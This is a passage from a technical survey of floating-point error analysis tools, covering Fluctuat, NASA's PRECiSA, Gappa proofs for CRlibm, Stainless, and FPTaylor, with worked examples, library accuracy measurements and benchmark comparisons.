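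Before resorting to widening, Fluctuat stores its bounds with fewer and fewer digits. In an example from Goubault and colleagues, each pass of a loop shrinks the old error to a tenth and adds a new error of at most 1. The exact bound goes 1, 1.1, 1.11, 1.111 and keeps growing. When rounded up to three significant digits at each pass, the bound goes 1, 1.1, 1.11, 1.12 and stays at 1.12.

Merging after every pass works poorly for digital filters, because a single pass can stretch the set of values before later passes shrink it. So Fluctuat can treat a block of passes as one. Delmas, Goubault and colleagues tried this in *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software* (2009), on a filter whose new output contains 1.4 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before. The influence of old outputs shrinks to about 84% of its previous size with each pass, and to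 about 17% after ten passes, so longer blocks give tighter results, though they take longer to analyze.

| Passes per block | Time | Output range | Roundoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 s | −6.30 to 7.96 | 5.15 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 30 | 167 s | −5.18 to 6.84 | 3.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 60 | 418 s | −5.12 to 6.78 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| First 100 passes only, fully unrolled | not given | −1.09 to 2.76 | 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

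The first three rows hold for an endless run. The last is tighter but says nothing about pass 101.

For some loops, the rounding error has no finite bound. Delmas and colleagues give the example of a single-precision clock that advances by 0.1 each pass. Binary arithmetic can't represent 0.1 exactly, and the additions round in the same direction for long stretches, so after almost 20,000 passes the clock is about 0.03% fast. The error keeps growing, so no fixpoint for an unlimited number of passes can contain it. A simulator that keeps time this way has the same problem unless the analysis covers a fixed number of steps.

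Goubault and Putot's 2011 paper has a more extreme case, a sequence devised by Jean-Michel Muller:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 111 − (1130 − 3000/*x*ₙ₋₁)/*x*ₙ, starting from 11/2 and 61/11

The sequence approaches 6 in exact arithmetic, but the slightest rounding error eventually sends it to 100, whatever the precision. Fluctuat analyzed 100 passes in under 0.15 seconds and correctly reported a floating-point value of 100, a real value just under 6 and an error of 94. For an arbitrary number of passes, it gives no finite bound on either the real value or the error.

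Fluctuat can also fail to find a bound because its analysis is too coarse. With intervals alone, it reaches no fixpoint for digital filters of this kind. The square-root routine needed so many pieces because its formula is far from linear over the whole input range. The 2007 version could split the ranges of at most two inputs, to limit the number of runs.

Users must supply an error value for library calls such as the logarithm. The reactor software takes a logarithm before filtering, and the floating-point standard of the time did not specify how accurate a logarithm must be, so the team entered an error by hand. The result for the complete filter depends on that number. Square root needs no such value, and the analyzer can treat it like an addition.

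Fluctuat isn't designed to prove that a program is free of exceptions. If an operation might overflow, Fluctuat reports that the result could be anything. Delmas and colleagues suggest using Astrée to rule out exceptions in the whole program and to supply the input ranges for Fluctuat.

### Airbus's library functions

Airbus writes its own versions of functions such as sine, so Fluctuat could analyze their source code instead of relying on a given figure for their error. The real code is confidential, so Delmas and colleagues published similar examples.

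Their arctangent function uses the formula *x*(1 − *x*²/(3 + 1.8*x*²)) for *x* between 0 and 1 and derives all other values from it. Fluctuat took 10 milliseconds to compute a single roundoff bound of 4.83 × 10⁻¹⁶ that covers every finite double-precision input. This bound doesn't include method error, which is the difference between the formula's exact value and the true arctangent. At *x* = 1 the formula gives 0.7917, but the true value is 0.7854, so the method error there is about 13 trillion times the roundoff bound.

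The sine function took much more work. It interpolates between values in a table with one entry for each half degree from 0 to 180. For larger angles, it first subtracts a multiple of 360. The first analysis took 1.5 seconds and produced infinite ranges, along with a warning that converting a very large angle to an integer could fail. After the team restricted the angles, Fluctuat still gave an upper bound of 3 × 10¹² for the sine.

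This time the cause was a real bug. The function computes (*x* + 180)/360 and drops the fraction to decide how many full turns to subtract. For an angle just below 540 degrees, the exact quotient is just below 2, but it can round up to 2. The function then subtracts 720 degrees instead of 360, gets about −180 instead of 180, and reads past the end of the table. The team fixed this by adding another entry to the table.

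Next the team divided the range from −180 to 180 degrees into 720 equal pieces. After four hours, the roundoff bound was 0.0175, which is useless for a table accurate to 0.0001. Single executions suggested that the real error was around 10⁻¹⁶, so the large bound had to come from the analysis itself. Every piece began and ended at a table entry, where the integer index changes. The team wrote a new test program that analyzed each table point separately and each interval between points, excluding its endpoints. This took 97 seconds and gave a bound of 4.97 × 10⁻¹⁶.

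The engineers' main job was therefore to find out why a bound was bad and divide the inputs accordingly. Fluctuat helps by showing where the error comes from, but someone still has to understand the code.

### When the two executions take different branches

Fluctuat had also warned that the sine function's test for negative angles was unstable. The angle was −180 in floating point, so the test succeeded, but 180 in real arithmetic, so the test failed. At the time, Fluctuat assumed that the real and floating-point executions always take the same branch. It issued a warning when it found that they might not, since its roundoff bound could then be wrong.

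In *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, Goubault and Putot (2013) explain why with a short program. It sets *y* to *x* + 2 if *x* ≤ 2, and to *x* otherwise. The real value of *x* is between 1 and 3, and the floating-point value is larger by a small error *u*, say 0.00001.

In either branch, the error in *y* is *u*, apart from the rounding of the addition. An analyzer that merges the two branches also reports an error of *u* after the conditional. But if the real value is 2, the exact program takes the first branch and returns 4, while the floating-point program has 2.00001, takes the second branch and returns that value. The error is nearly 2, about 200,000 times the reported bound.

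Goubault and Putot's solution is to work out which inputs can cause such a split and how far apart the branches are for those inputs:

1. The real value of *x* is 2 + ε₁, and the floating-point value is 2 + ε₁ + *u*.
2. The real execution takes the first branch if ε₁ ≤ 0. The floating-point execution takes the second if ε₁ > −*u*. Both happen when −*u* < ε₁ ≤ 0, that is, when the real *x* is 2 or just below.
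3. For the same input, the second branch gives 2 + ε₁ and the first gives 4 + ε₁. The difference is −2.
4. Fluctuat adds a discontinuity error of −2 to the usual roundoff error, but only for the inputs found in step 2.

The opposite split adds nothing, because it would require ε₁ to be both above 0 and at most −*u*, which is impossible.

The old bounds could be far too small. One of the paper's examples, adapted from an industrial square-root function, uses different polynomials below and above 2, and its input has an error of up to 0.001. The old analysis gave an error bound of 0.00053. But at 2, one polynomial gives 1.4142 and the other 1.4375, so the error can reach about 0.0233, more than 40 times the bound. The new analysis gives a bound of 0.0394, which is larger than necessary but sound.

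Airbus's arctangent example has a similar jump. Just above *x* = 1, the function switches to π/2 minus the formula's value for 1/*x*, and its result drops from 0.7917 to 0.7791. Delmas and colleagues concluded that the function cannot amplify errors in its input, but they had analyzed each side of 1 separately because their sensitivity analysis couldn't handle unstable tests. Even a tiny input error that carries *x* across 1 changes the answer by about 0.0125.

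Many unstable tests are harmless. Control programs often describe a curve by several straight segments that meet at their ends, and near a meeting point it hardly matters which segment the program uses. For one such function with an input error of 0.00001, the new analysis bounds the total error at 0.0000355, even though every test is unstable. In slides with the same title as the paper, Goubault and Putot (2015) point out that most tests are potentially unstable when an analysis covers a whole range of inputs, so only warning about them isn't practical. A reward that adds a bonus when a distance falls below a threshold jumps at that threshold, so the error bound there has to include the bonus.

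The method can also report a jump that doesn't exist. If both branches compute *x*², the analyzer introduces a separate noise symbol in each, so the results can seem to differ by up to 0.25 at the boundary. Goubault and Putot reduce this apparent difference with a more accurate approximation near the test.

Loops that run until an answer stops changing also contain unstable tests. For a single-precision version of the Householder square-root method, with inputs between 16 and 16.002, Fluctuat proved that the real-arithmetic result is within 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ of the true root. It could guarantee only 1.19 × 10⁻⁶ for the floating-point result, mainly because rounding can change when the loop stops. The 2011 paper reports that with a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁸, the single-precision loop never ends for an input of 16.000005. For the double-precision loop, Fluctuat proved in 3 seconds that inputs between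 16 and 16.1 always end after six passes.

### NASA's programs that warn about unstable tests

A discontinuity term shows how much error a wrong branch could introduce, but the program can still take it. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz, 2020) instead describes how to generate programs that stop with a warning when they might take the wrong branch.

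One toolchain uses PRECiSA, a NASA analyzer that computes a roundoff bound for each combination of real and floating-point branches. The user writes the algorithm in real arithmetic, in the language of the PVS theorem prover. The toolchain then generates a C program, and PVS automatically checks a proof that whenever the program finishes without a warning, it has taken the same branches as the real-arithmetic algorithm. The user still has to supply the invariants for any loops. Fluctuat produces no proof that another program can check.

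The example comes from DAIDALUS, a NASA library that helps unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic. A function calculates how long two aircraft will take to reach the same altitude from their relative altitude *s* and relative vertical speed *v*. If *s*·*v* is negative, the aircraft are converging and the function returns −*s*/*v*. Otherwise it returns 0. When *v* is close to zero, its sign greatly affects the result. With *s* = 300 m, a speed of −0.001 m/s gives 300,000 seconds, while +0.001 m/s gives 0.

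The generated function uses two stricter tests, with a safety margin *m* that is at least as large as the roundoff error in *s*·*v*:

- If the computed *s*·*v* is less than −*m*, return −*s*/*v*.
- If it is at least *m*, return 0.
- Otherwise, return a warning.

If the computed product is below −*m*, the exact product is also negative, and if it is at least *m*, the exact product is not negative. The two executions can therefore disagree only when the computed product is at least −*m* but less than *m*, and the program warns in that case.

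For *s* between 0 and 1,000 and *v* between 1 and 200 in double precision, PRECiSA gives a margin of 4.01 × 10⁻¹¹. We can reproduce this number by hand by adding the largest changes to the product from rounding *v* (1.42 × 10⁻¹¹), *s* (1.14 × 10⁻¹¹), and the product itself (1.46 × 10⁻¹¹). If the function returns a number, PVS confirms that it is within 7.35 × 10⁻¹³ of the exact answer.

The same example can also produce false warnings. Neither *s* nor *v* is negative in this range, so the correct answer is always 0 and rounding can't change the branch. But if the aircraft are at the same altitude, *s* and the product are both 0, and the function warns because 0 is less than the margin. PRECiSA sets the margin for the largest products in the range, but the program also applies it to the smallest. The margin is extremely small, but exact zeros could be common if altitudes arrive in whole feet.

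Another DAIDALUS function calls this one to predict the aircraft's vertical separation, so it must also return a warning whenever this one does. Nobody has published a rate of false warnings for the method. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018), which introduced an earlier version of the method, acknowledges that false warnings can occur and calls for an extensive experimental evaluation. Titolo and colleagues were still calling for one two years later. A reward function generated this way would also need a rule for what the agent receives after a warning, and training would then optimize against that rule.

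### Size and availability

Fluctuat's published cases are much smaller than Astrée's. In 2011, Goubault and Putot reported that Fluctuat analyzed about 10,000 lines of navigation code in 33 seconds but took 188 seconds on about 800 lines that monitor a physical process. A 1,000-line part of a navigation program took 520 seconds because the analysis unrolled 20,000 passes of a loop. Running time depends more on arithmetic and loops than on the number of lines. Delmas and colleagues mention a separate study of a 33,000-line program for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo spacecraft.

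It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Fluctuat or who can obtain it. In 2009, Delmas and colleagues described plans for an industrial version, a spin-off company and a partial transfer to two software firms, AbsInt and Esterel. Titolo and colleagues called Fluctuat a commercial tool in 2020 but named no seller. PRECiSA is easier to get, since NASA distributes it on GitHub.

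## Gappa: proofs about mathematical library functions

Fluctuat's users had to enter an error for the logarithm by hand. Gappa is a tool that can prove bounds on such errors, and on values, in short pieces of numerical code. It writes out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. *Certification of bounds on expressions involving rounded operators*, by Marc Daumas and Guillaume Melquiond, presents Gappa and reports its use on CRlibm, a library of elementary functions such as sine and the logarithm.

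### Why CRlibm needs an error bound

CRlibm aims for correct rounding, which in the default mode means returning the double closest to the exact value. The exact value is almost always irrational, so the library computes an approximation with extra digits and rounds that. The result can be wrong when the approximation lies close to the midpoint between two doubles, because a small error can put it on the wrong side. Libraries of this kind usually begin with a fast calculation and repeat it with more digits only if the error could affect the rounding.

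That test needs a proven bound on the error of the fast calculation. The library can return the wrong double if the bound is too small, and does the slow calculation more often than necessary if it is too large. With a relative error bound of 2⁻⁶⁷·²⁴, which Gappa proved for the sine code below, about one result in 10,000 to 20,000 would need the slow calculation, assuming the extra digits are spread evenly. With a bound of 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in 100 would need it.

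CRlibm's developers first wrote their proofs by hand. *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa* (de Dinechin, Lauter and Melquiond, 2008) reports that the proof for one function was tens of pages long, mistakes were common, and a small change to the code could invalidate the whole proof.

### Enclosures and rewriting

Gappa works only with real numbers. It treats a floating-point operation as an exact operation followed by a rounding function, written ∘, so the code `2*x - 1` becomes ∘(∘(2*x*) − 1). The user states enclosures, which are intervals known to contain certain expressions, and asks for an enclosure of another expression, such as the difference between the computed and exact values.

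Interval arithmetic alone would ignore any link between *a* and *b* when bounding ∘(*a*) − *b*. If the two are known to be within 0.001 of each other, Gappa can use this by rewriting the difference as

(∘(*a*) − *a*) + (*a* − *b*)

The first bracket is a single rounding error and the second is at most 0.001 in size. Gappa has a database of such rules and tries many of them on the same expression. Each resulting interval contains the true value, so their intersection does too.

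Gappa also tracks how many binary digits a number needs, which lets it recognize operations that cause no rounding. De Dinechin and colleagues give the example of *x* − *y* in single precision, with *x* between 3.2 and 3.3 and *y* between 1.4 and 1.8. Since *x* is a multiple of 2⁻²² and *y* a multiple of 2⁻²³, the difference is a multiple of 2⁻²³. It is also at most 1.9, so it fits into 24 binary digits and the subtraction is exact.

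The method suits loop-free code of up to several hundred operations. For a loop, someone has to supply an invariant, and Gappa can then help prove that one pass preserves it.

### A script for the sine

CRlibm's sine function first reduces its argument to a number *y* between −π/512 and π/512, then evaluates the polynomial *y* + *s*₃*y*³ + *s*₅*y*⁵ + *s*₇*y*⁷. The coefficients are close to −1/6, 1/120 and −1/5040. One double can't hold *y* accurately enough, so the program stores it as the sum of two doubles, `yh` and a much smaller `yl`. To save time, it leaves `yl` out of most of the calculation.

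Here is a shortened version of the Gappa script from de Dinechin and colleagues, with simpler names and without the lines that define the coefficients:

```
@dbl = float<ieee_64, ne>;      # round to the nearest double
yh = dbl(a);   yl = dbl(b);

# what the C code computes
y2 dbl= yh * yh;
t  dbl= y2 * (s3 + y2 * (s5 + y2 * s7));
r  dbl= yl + yh * t;
s  = yh + r;

# the same polynomial without rounding, for the exact argument Y
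T = Y*Y * (s3 + Y*Y * (s5 + Y*Y * s7));
P = Y + Y * T;

{ |yl / yh| <= 1b-53
  /\ |yh + yl| in [1b-200, 6.29e-3]
  /\ |(yh + yl - Y) / Y| <= 2.53e-23
  /\ |(P - SinY) / SinY| <= 2.26e-24
  -> (s - SinY) / SinY in ? }
```

`dbl=` adds a rounding after every operation on that line, and `1b-53` means 2⁻⁵³. The line for `s` has no rounding because the C code keeps this sum exactly, as a pair of doubles. This method works if `r` is no larger than `yh`, so the full script also includes that condition for Gappa to prove. Inside the braces, the four assumptions come before the arrow, and the relative error that Gappa must bound comes after it.

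Gappa finds no answer to this. The computed sine and the exact one can each be as small as about 10⁻⁶⁰ or as large as 0.006, so the intervals alone allow one to be about 10⁵⁸ times the other.

The user has to supply intermediate steps. One is *S* = (`yh` + `yl`)(1 + `t`), which removes the last roundings from `s`. The exact polynomial is *P* = *Y*(1 + *T*), so *S* and *P* have the same form, but Gappa still can't bound the relative difference between them. The user therefore adds a hint, an instruction to try another way of writing the expression:

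(*S* − *P*)/*P* → *E*(1 + *t*)/(1 + *T*) + *T*·((*t* − *T*)/*T*)/(1 + *T*)

*E* is the relative error of `yh` + `yl`, which the third assumption limits to 2.53 × 10⁻²³. The two sides of the hint are algebraically equal, but the right side no longer divides one widely varying quantity by another. *T* is at most 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ in size, the relative error of *t* is a few times 10⁻¹⁶ (which takes more hints to prove), and both 1 + *t* and 1 + *T* are close to 1. Interval arithmetic now gives a limit of about 4 × 10⁻²¹. Gappa issues a warning if it can't confirm that the two sides of a hint are equal.

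We can roughly check the final bound by hand. The correction to `yh` is at most 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ times as large as `yh`, so one rounding error of size *u* in the correction changes the sine by at most 7.3 × 10⁻²² of its value. The errors add up as follows:

| Source of error | Multiples of 7.3 × 10⁻²² |
|---|---|
| Rounding `yh * t` and the sum `r` | 2 |
| Leaving out `yl * t` | 1 |
| Using `yh` instead of *y* in the square | 2 |
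| Rounding the square, the bracket and `t` | 3 |

The total is 5.9 × 10⁻²¹. Gappa's bound is 2⁻⁶⁷·²⁴, or 5.7 × 10⁻²¹.

The complete script has more than 150 lines, half of them hints. Gappa runs it in a few seconds and generates a proof of more than 7,000 lines. De Dinechin and colleagues needed six months to work out a good method for writing such scripts, and they write that using Gappa takes as much understanding of the code as a paper proof, but much less work. A logarithm function needed only a few hints because its proof could avoid the division by using absolute errors.

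### What is left to trust

Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, checks these proofs and accepts one only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Users don't have to trust Gappa, because Coq would reject the proof if a bug in Gappa's search or interval arithmetic led to a wrong bound. Daumas and Melquiond suggested using Gappa in the same way to check Fluctuat's results, since Gappa could not prove a false bound.

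The published sine script doesn't quite meet this standard. According to a comment in the file, it runs only with an option that lets Gappa assume some denominators are not zero, and a formal proof would take more work.

Even a complete proof covers only the statement in the script. Someone has to translate the C code into that statement, and the compiler and processor have to keep the operations in the same order and in double precision. The translation is simple here because it mostly replaces `=` with `dbl=`.

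The assumptions inside the braces also come from outside Gappa. Gappa has no built-in sine, so it can't check that the polynomial is within 2.26 × 10⁻²⁴ of the true sine. CRlibm's developers originally estimated this figure with the mathematics program Maple, and later switched to Sollya, which computes a safe bound. *Formal verification of a floating-point elementary function* (Melquiond, 2015) describes a way to prove the approximation bound for an exponential function as well, by combining Gappa with Coq.Interval, which can prove such bounds inside Coq.

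Gappa's arithmetic has no infinity or NaN. Its rounding function has no upper limit, so it rounds 10⁴⁰⁰ like any other number. To rule out overflow, the user must also ask Gappa to prove that every intermediate result stays within the range of a double.

### Programs that call exp or pow

Few libraries come with proofs like CRlibm's, so an analyzer for programs that call `exp` usually takes the function's accuracy as given. It replaces the call with

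fl(exp(*z*)) = exp(*z*)(1 + *e*), with |*e*| ≤ *b*

and the number *b* comes from a setting or a table. Real2Float, the tool described in *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015), treats such functions this way, and FPTaylor and Daisy, the subjects of the next two sections, rely on similar assumptions. The final bound contains *b* multiplied by however much the rest of the program amplifies an error in that call. If the installed library is less accurate than *b*, the bound may be false, and nothing in the analyzer's output would show it.

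The best recent measurements come from Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, who tested 13 libraries. They give errors in units in the last place, or ulps. One ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers of about that size, and a correctly rounded result is off by at most half an ulp. These are some of the largest errors they found in double precision:

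| Library | exp | log | atan2 | pow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU libc 2.42 | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.523 |
| Intel 2025.2.1 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.548 | 1.73 |
| LLVM 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | infinite |
| Microsoft 2022 | 1.50 | 0.577 | 0.750 | 91.3 |
| OpenLibm 0.8.7 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 1.55 | 636 |
| CUDA 12.8 (graphics processors) | 0.928 | 0.564 | 1.77 | 1.84 |

An analyzer that assumes every function is accurate to within one ulp would underestimate the error of `pow` in five of these six libraries. LLVM's error is infinite because, for one pair of very large inputs, `pow` returns minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

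OpenLibm's error of 636 ulps is a relative error of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so it is less serious than it looks. It occurs when the program raises about 1.000000165 to the power of 3.84 billion, which gives about 5.5 × 10²⁷⁵. Libraries generally compute *x*^*y* from *y*·log *x*, which is about 635 here, so a relative error in the logarithm becomes about 635 times as large in the result. Reward code is unlikely to use such inputs, but an analyzer that covers a wide input range has to allow for them.

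Microsoft's error of 1.5 ulps is much smaller but could do more harm. It occurs at an input of about −744.03, where the exact result is about 1.5 times the smallest positive double. If `exp` is accurate to one ulp, it can return only one or two times that double. Both are positive, so an analyzer could prove that taking the logarithm of the result is safe. With an error of 1.5 ulps, `exp` must have returned either zero or three times the smallest positive double. If it returned zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and the program raises an exception that the analyzer had ruled out.

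For double precision, all these figures are the largest errors that a search found, so the real maximum could be higher. Single precision has few enough numbers that Gladman and colleagues could test every input of each one-argument function. The maximum errors found this way are exact, but only for the tested library version and hardware, since some libraries run different code on different processors.

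People have also misread published error tables. According to the GNU C Library's *Errors in Math Functions*, the library's main test suite flags only errors above 9 ulps in most formats. Zimmermann (2023), in *largest known errors*, complained that readers had taken 9 ulps as the maximum for every function, when the Bessel function `j0` can be off by at least 4.51 × 10¹⁴ ulps. This happens next to a zero of the function, so the absolute error is tiny, but the relative error is between 5% and 10%.

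In February, Zimmermann (2026) announced in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that Microsoft's 2026 version fixes several of the reported problems. At least one library now has a correctly rounded version of every standard one-argument function in double precision except `atan`, `cosh`, `sinh` and `tanh`. Zimmermann's August update adds that Intel's library lets programmers choose such versions by name, for example `cr_log` instead of `log`. For a correctly rounded function, an analyzer can use the same bound, *e* ≤ *u*, as for an addition.

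### Stainless: proofs about infinity and NaN

Stainless verifies programs written in Scala. The programmer specifies the conditions a function's inputs must meet and the properties its result must have. Stainless turns these specifications into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers, programs that either prove a formula or look for values that violate it. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026) added support for floating-point numbers, including the infinities and NaN that Gappa leaves out.

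One of their examples is a function from Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. It computes a gradient, which tells a learning algorithm how to adjust its predictions:

−4 · *label* / (1 + exp(2 · *label* · *prediction*))

Gilot and colleagues required both inputs to be finite and used Stainless to check whether the result could ever be NaN. It found a counterexample with an enormous label and a prediction of 0. The program multiplies from left to right, so 2 · *label* overflows to infinity if the label is above about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Infinity times 0 is NaN, which passes through the exponential, the addition and the division.

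They fixed the function by regrouping the multiplications to the right, and Stainless proved the new version free of NaN. In the exponent, this means computing *label* · *prediction* first. Changing only the exponent would not be enough, because with a label of 10³⁰⁸ and a prediction of 1, the numerator and the denominator would both overflow, and infinity divided by infinity is also NaN. Dividing the label by the denominator before multiplying by −4 prevents this, because the label is finite and the denominator is at least 1.

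The proof rules out NaN, but the regrouped function can still overflow. A label of 10³⁰⁸ and a prediction of 0 give −2 × 10³⁰⁸, which a double stores as minus infinity. Real labels are far smaller, and a tighter input range would have removed the counterexample without any change to the code.

### A verified mathematical library

SMT solvers have no built-in exponential function, and the library code that computes it is usually too complicated to include in the formula. Stainless therefore replaces each mathematical function with a short list of facts, such as its range and exactly which inputs give NaN, much as Airbus's engineers did with their sine stub for Astrée. KeY, an earlier verifier for Java, assumed such facts without proof. Gilot and colleagues proved them for library code that closely follows OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java.

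For 15 of the 18 functions that need this treatment, they rewrote the original code so that it assigns each variable only once, then compared the two versions on ten million random inputs. Sine, cosine and tangent needed larger changes. The original code subtracts multiples of π/2 from the argument in a loop that can start again with more digits, and proving that this loop always ends would have been very hard. The new code uses a fixed number of digits. Its results stayed within one ulp of OpenJDK's in every test, including all single-precision inputs and ten billion random doubles.

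The proofs therefore apply to the rewritten code, and only testing connects it to the code that Java programs run. Unlike CRlibm's proofs, they establish ranges, signs and special values but not accuracy, so they can't supply the number *b* that a roundoff analyzer needs.

### Tests on code from GitHub

Gilot and colleagues then tried Stainless on 103 functions from open-source Scala projects. They grouped the functions into 79 test cases and wrote the specifications themselves. Stainless proved the specification or found a real counterexample in 82% of these cases.

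This figure is weak evidence about Scala code in general. The researchers drew 500 functions at random and discarded many because they did no arithmetic or were not part of the project's own source code. They dropped about 60% of the rest because the functions called outside libraries or used language features that Stainless doesn't support. The 79 cases also include 18 corrected versions of functions in which Stainless had found a fault.

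Calls to elementary functions caused most of the failures. In 8 of the 19 cases with such calls, the counterexample was false. The solver uses only a list of facts about these functions, so it can assign exp(1) any value that agrees with the list, even one that the real function never returns. A longer list would remove some of these errors.

Stainless turns loops into recursive functions, and the programmer may have to supply invariants for them. It doesn't support the floating-point remainder operator, which programs often use to wrap angles at 360 degrees.

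By default, Stainless requires a proof that neither side of a comparison is NaN. This is its simplest check and probably the most useful one for reward code. Nine of the 103 functions compared floating-point numbers, and none of them handled NaN properly. One of the nine measures how far an object lies outside the edge of a map, and returns 0 if the position is neither below the minimum nor above the maximum. Both comparisons are false when the position is NaN, so the function returns 0, just as a NaN force could have avoided the penalties in Feldt's simulator.

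## FPTaylor: tight error bounds for short formulas

Gappa needed so many hints for the sine because it replaces each quantity with an interval early and loses track of how the quantities depend on each other. FPTaylor, a tool from the University of Utah, keeps the error as a formula in the inputs and looks for its largest value only at the end. *Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-Off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions* (Solovyev, Baranowski and colleagues, 2018) explains the method and compares FPTaylor with five other tools on 24 short formulas.

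### One error variable per operation

Their introductory example is *t*/(*t* + 1), where *t* is a floating-point number between 0 and 999. The program adds and then divides, and each operation can round. FPTaylor gives the addition an error variable *e*₁ and the division an error variable *e*₂, both at most *u* in size. By the rounding model, the program returns

*t*(1 + *e*₂) / ((*t* + 1)(1 + *e*₁))

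If both error variables are zero, this is the exact answer. Because they are tiny, the result is almost linear in them, and a first-order Taylor expansion describes it well. The expansion multiplies each error variable by the derivative of the result with respect to that variable:

computed − exact ≈ −(*t*/(*t* + 1))·*e*₁ + (*t*/(*t* + 1))·*e*₂

The worst case is *e*₁ = −*u* and *e*₂ = *u*, which gives an error of 2*u*·*t*/(*t* + 1). This error depends only on *t* and is largest at *t* = 999, where it is 1.998*u*, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

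Interval arithmetic does far worse on the same code. The sum *d* = *t* + 1 is at most 1,000, so its rounding error is at most 1,000*u*. An error in *d* changes the quotient by *t*/*d*² times as much. Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between *t* and *d*, so it combines the largest *t*, 999, with the smallest *d*, 1, even though *d* is 1 only when *t* is 0. This multiplies the error by 999 and gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, half a million times FPTaylor's. (Solovyev and colleagues get 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ from intervals because they use a slightly finer rounding model there.) In single precision, their interval bound is 0.03 and FPTaylor's is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a programmer who needed an accuracy of 0.001 and relied on the interval bound might switch to double precision unnecessarily.

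For a formula with *k* operations, the general bound is

|error| ≤ *u* · max(|∂*f*/∂*e*₁| + … + |∂*f*/∂*e*ₖ|) + *M*

where *f* is the formula with its error variables, the derivatives are taken with all error variables at zero, and the maximum is over the input range. *M* limits everything the first-order expansion leaves out, mainly terms in which two error variables multiply each other.

A rough estimate of *M* is usually good enough. By default, FPTaylor computes it with interval arithmetic, which again ignores the relationship between *t* and *d* and gives about 10⁹*u*² for this example. Since *u*² is 1.2 × 10⁻³², *M* is about 1.2 × 10⁻²³, less than a ten-millionth of the first-order bound. FPTaylor warns if *M* is large, since this often means that a denominator can get very close to zero.

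### Finding the worst input

FPTaylor passes the sum of derivatives to a global optimizer, a program that finds a guaranteed upper limit on a formula over a whole range. The Utah team wrote one called Gelpia, which cuts the range into pieces, computes an interval for each and concentrates on the pieces with the highest limits.

For *t*/(*t* + 1), interval arithmetic over the whole range gives an upper bound of 999. Cutting the range in half lowers the bound for the upper half to 999/500.5, just under 2, but the bound for the lower half is still 499.5. Repeatedly halving the lowest piece brings every bound below 2 after nine cuts in total. Cutting the whole range into finer pieces brings the overall bound as close to the true maximum of 0.999 as the user likes.

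The optimizer is needed only to bound the error over a range of inputs. In *Understanding Error Taylor Series*, Panchekha points out that for a single input, a program can evaluate the sum of derivatives as an ordinary expression.

FPTaylor also has a finer rounding model. The standard one allows an error of up to 16*u* for a result just below 16, but floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are evenly spaced, so the error there is never more than 8*u*. The finer model uses this spacing and can halve a bound. But its error formula jumps at every power of two, which many optimizers can't handle.

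With the standard model, FPTaylor can produce a proof for the proof assistant HOL Light to check. This check once exposed a serious bug, when HOL Light rejected a proof. FPTaylor had left out the parentheses around fractions when sending expressions to another program for simplification, so 1 divided by 111/100 became 1/111/100. Checking is slow. It took 28 minutes for one formula with 48 operations, and an average of 37 minutes each for three others with only 8 operations.

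For `exp`, `log`, `sin` and `cos`, the published bounds assume an error of at most 1.5*u*. Solovyev and colleagues chose this figure as a compromise, since they never observed more than 0.6 ulp in their trials. It corresponds to 0.75 ulp in the worst case, and three of the six libraries compared in the previous section have larger measured errors for `exp`. Users of those libraries have to raise the assumed error.

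### Comparison on shared benchmarks

The 24 benchmarks are formulas from physics, biology, control theory and mathematics, mostly taken from earlier papers on such tools. Twenty have fewer than 20 operations. Solovyev and colleagues ran every tool on the same machine, in double precision, and looked for the best settings for each. They treated the inputs as real numbers that the program must first round.

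The comparison included Gappa, Fluctuat, PRECiSA, Real2Float and Rosa, which combines affine forms with an SMT solver. The table summarizes the published bounds for the 20 formulas without elementary functions. A tool's typical ratio is the median of its bound divided by FPTaylor's. The times are totals for the 17 formulas that every tool completed.

| Tool | Typical ratio to FPTaylor's bound | Formulas with a bound at least 10 times as large | Formulas with no result | Time |
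|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gappa | 1.7 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 s |
| Gappa with hints | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 76 s |
| Fluctuat | 2.1 | 2 | 0 | 8 s |
| Fluctuat with divided ranges | 1.4 | 2 | 0 | 49 s |
| Rosa | 1.7 | 2 | 0 | 115 s |
| PRECiSA | 1.6 | 1 | 3 | 248 s |
| Real2Float | 2.0 | 6 | 1 | 475 s |
| FPTaylor, finer model | 1 | – | 0 | 21 s |

FPTaylor gave the tightest bound, or tied for it, on every formula except one, where Gappa with hints gave 8.6 × 10⁻¹³ and FPTaylor gave 1.1 × 10⁻¹². On most formulas, a programmer would hardly notice the difference between the tools, because a bound twice as large as it could be rarely matters when the true error is around 10⁻¹³. Gappa without hints also took a small fraction of the time.

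The main reason to use FPTaylor is its performance on the few formulas where other tools fail badly, all of which contain division. For a jet-engine formula, Gappa's bound was 8.3 million, or 4,500 with hints, and Fluctuat's was 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. FPTaylor's was 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The maximum error can't be much smaller, because S3FP, a tool that searches for inputs with large errors, found an input with an error of 7.1 × 10⁻¹². On all 24 formulas, FPTaylor's bound was at most 1.9 times the largest error S3FP found.

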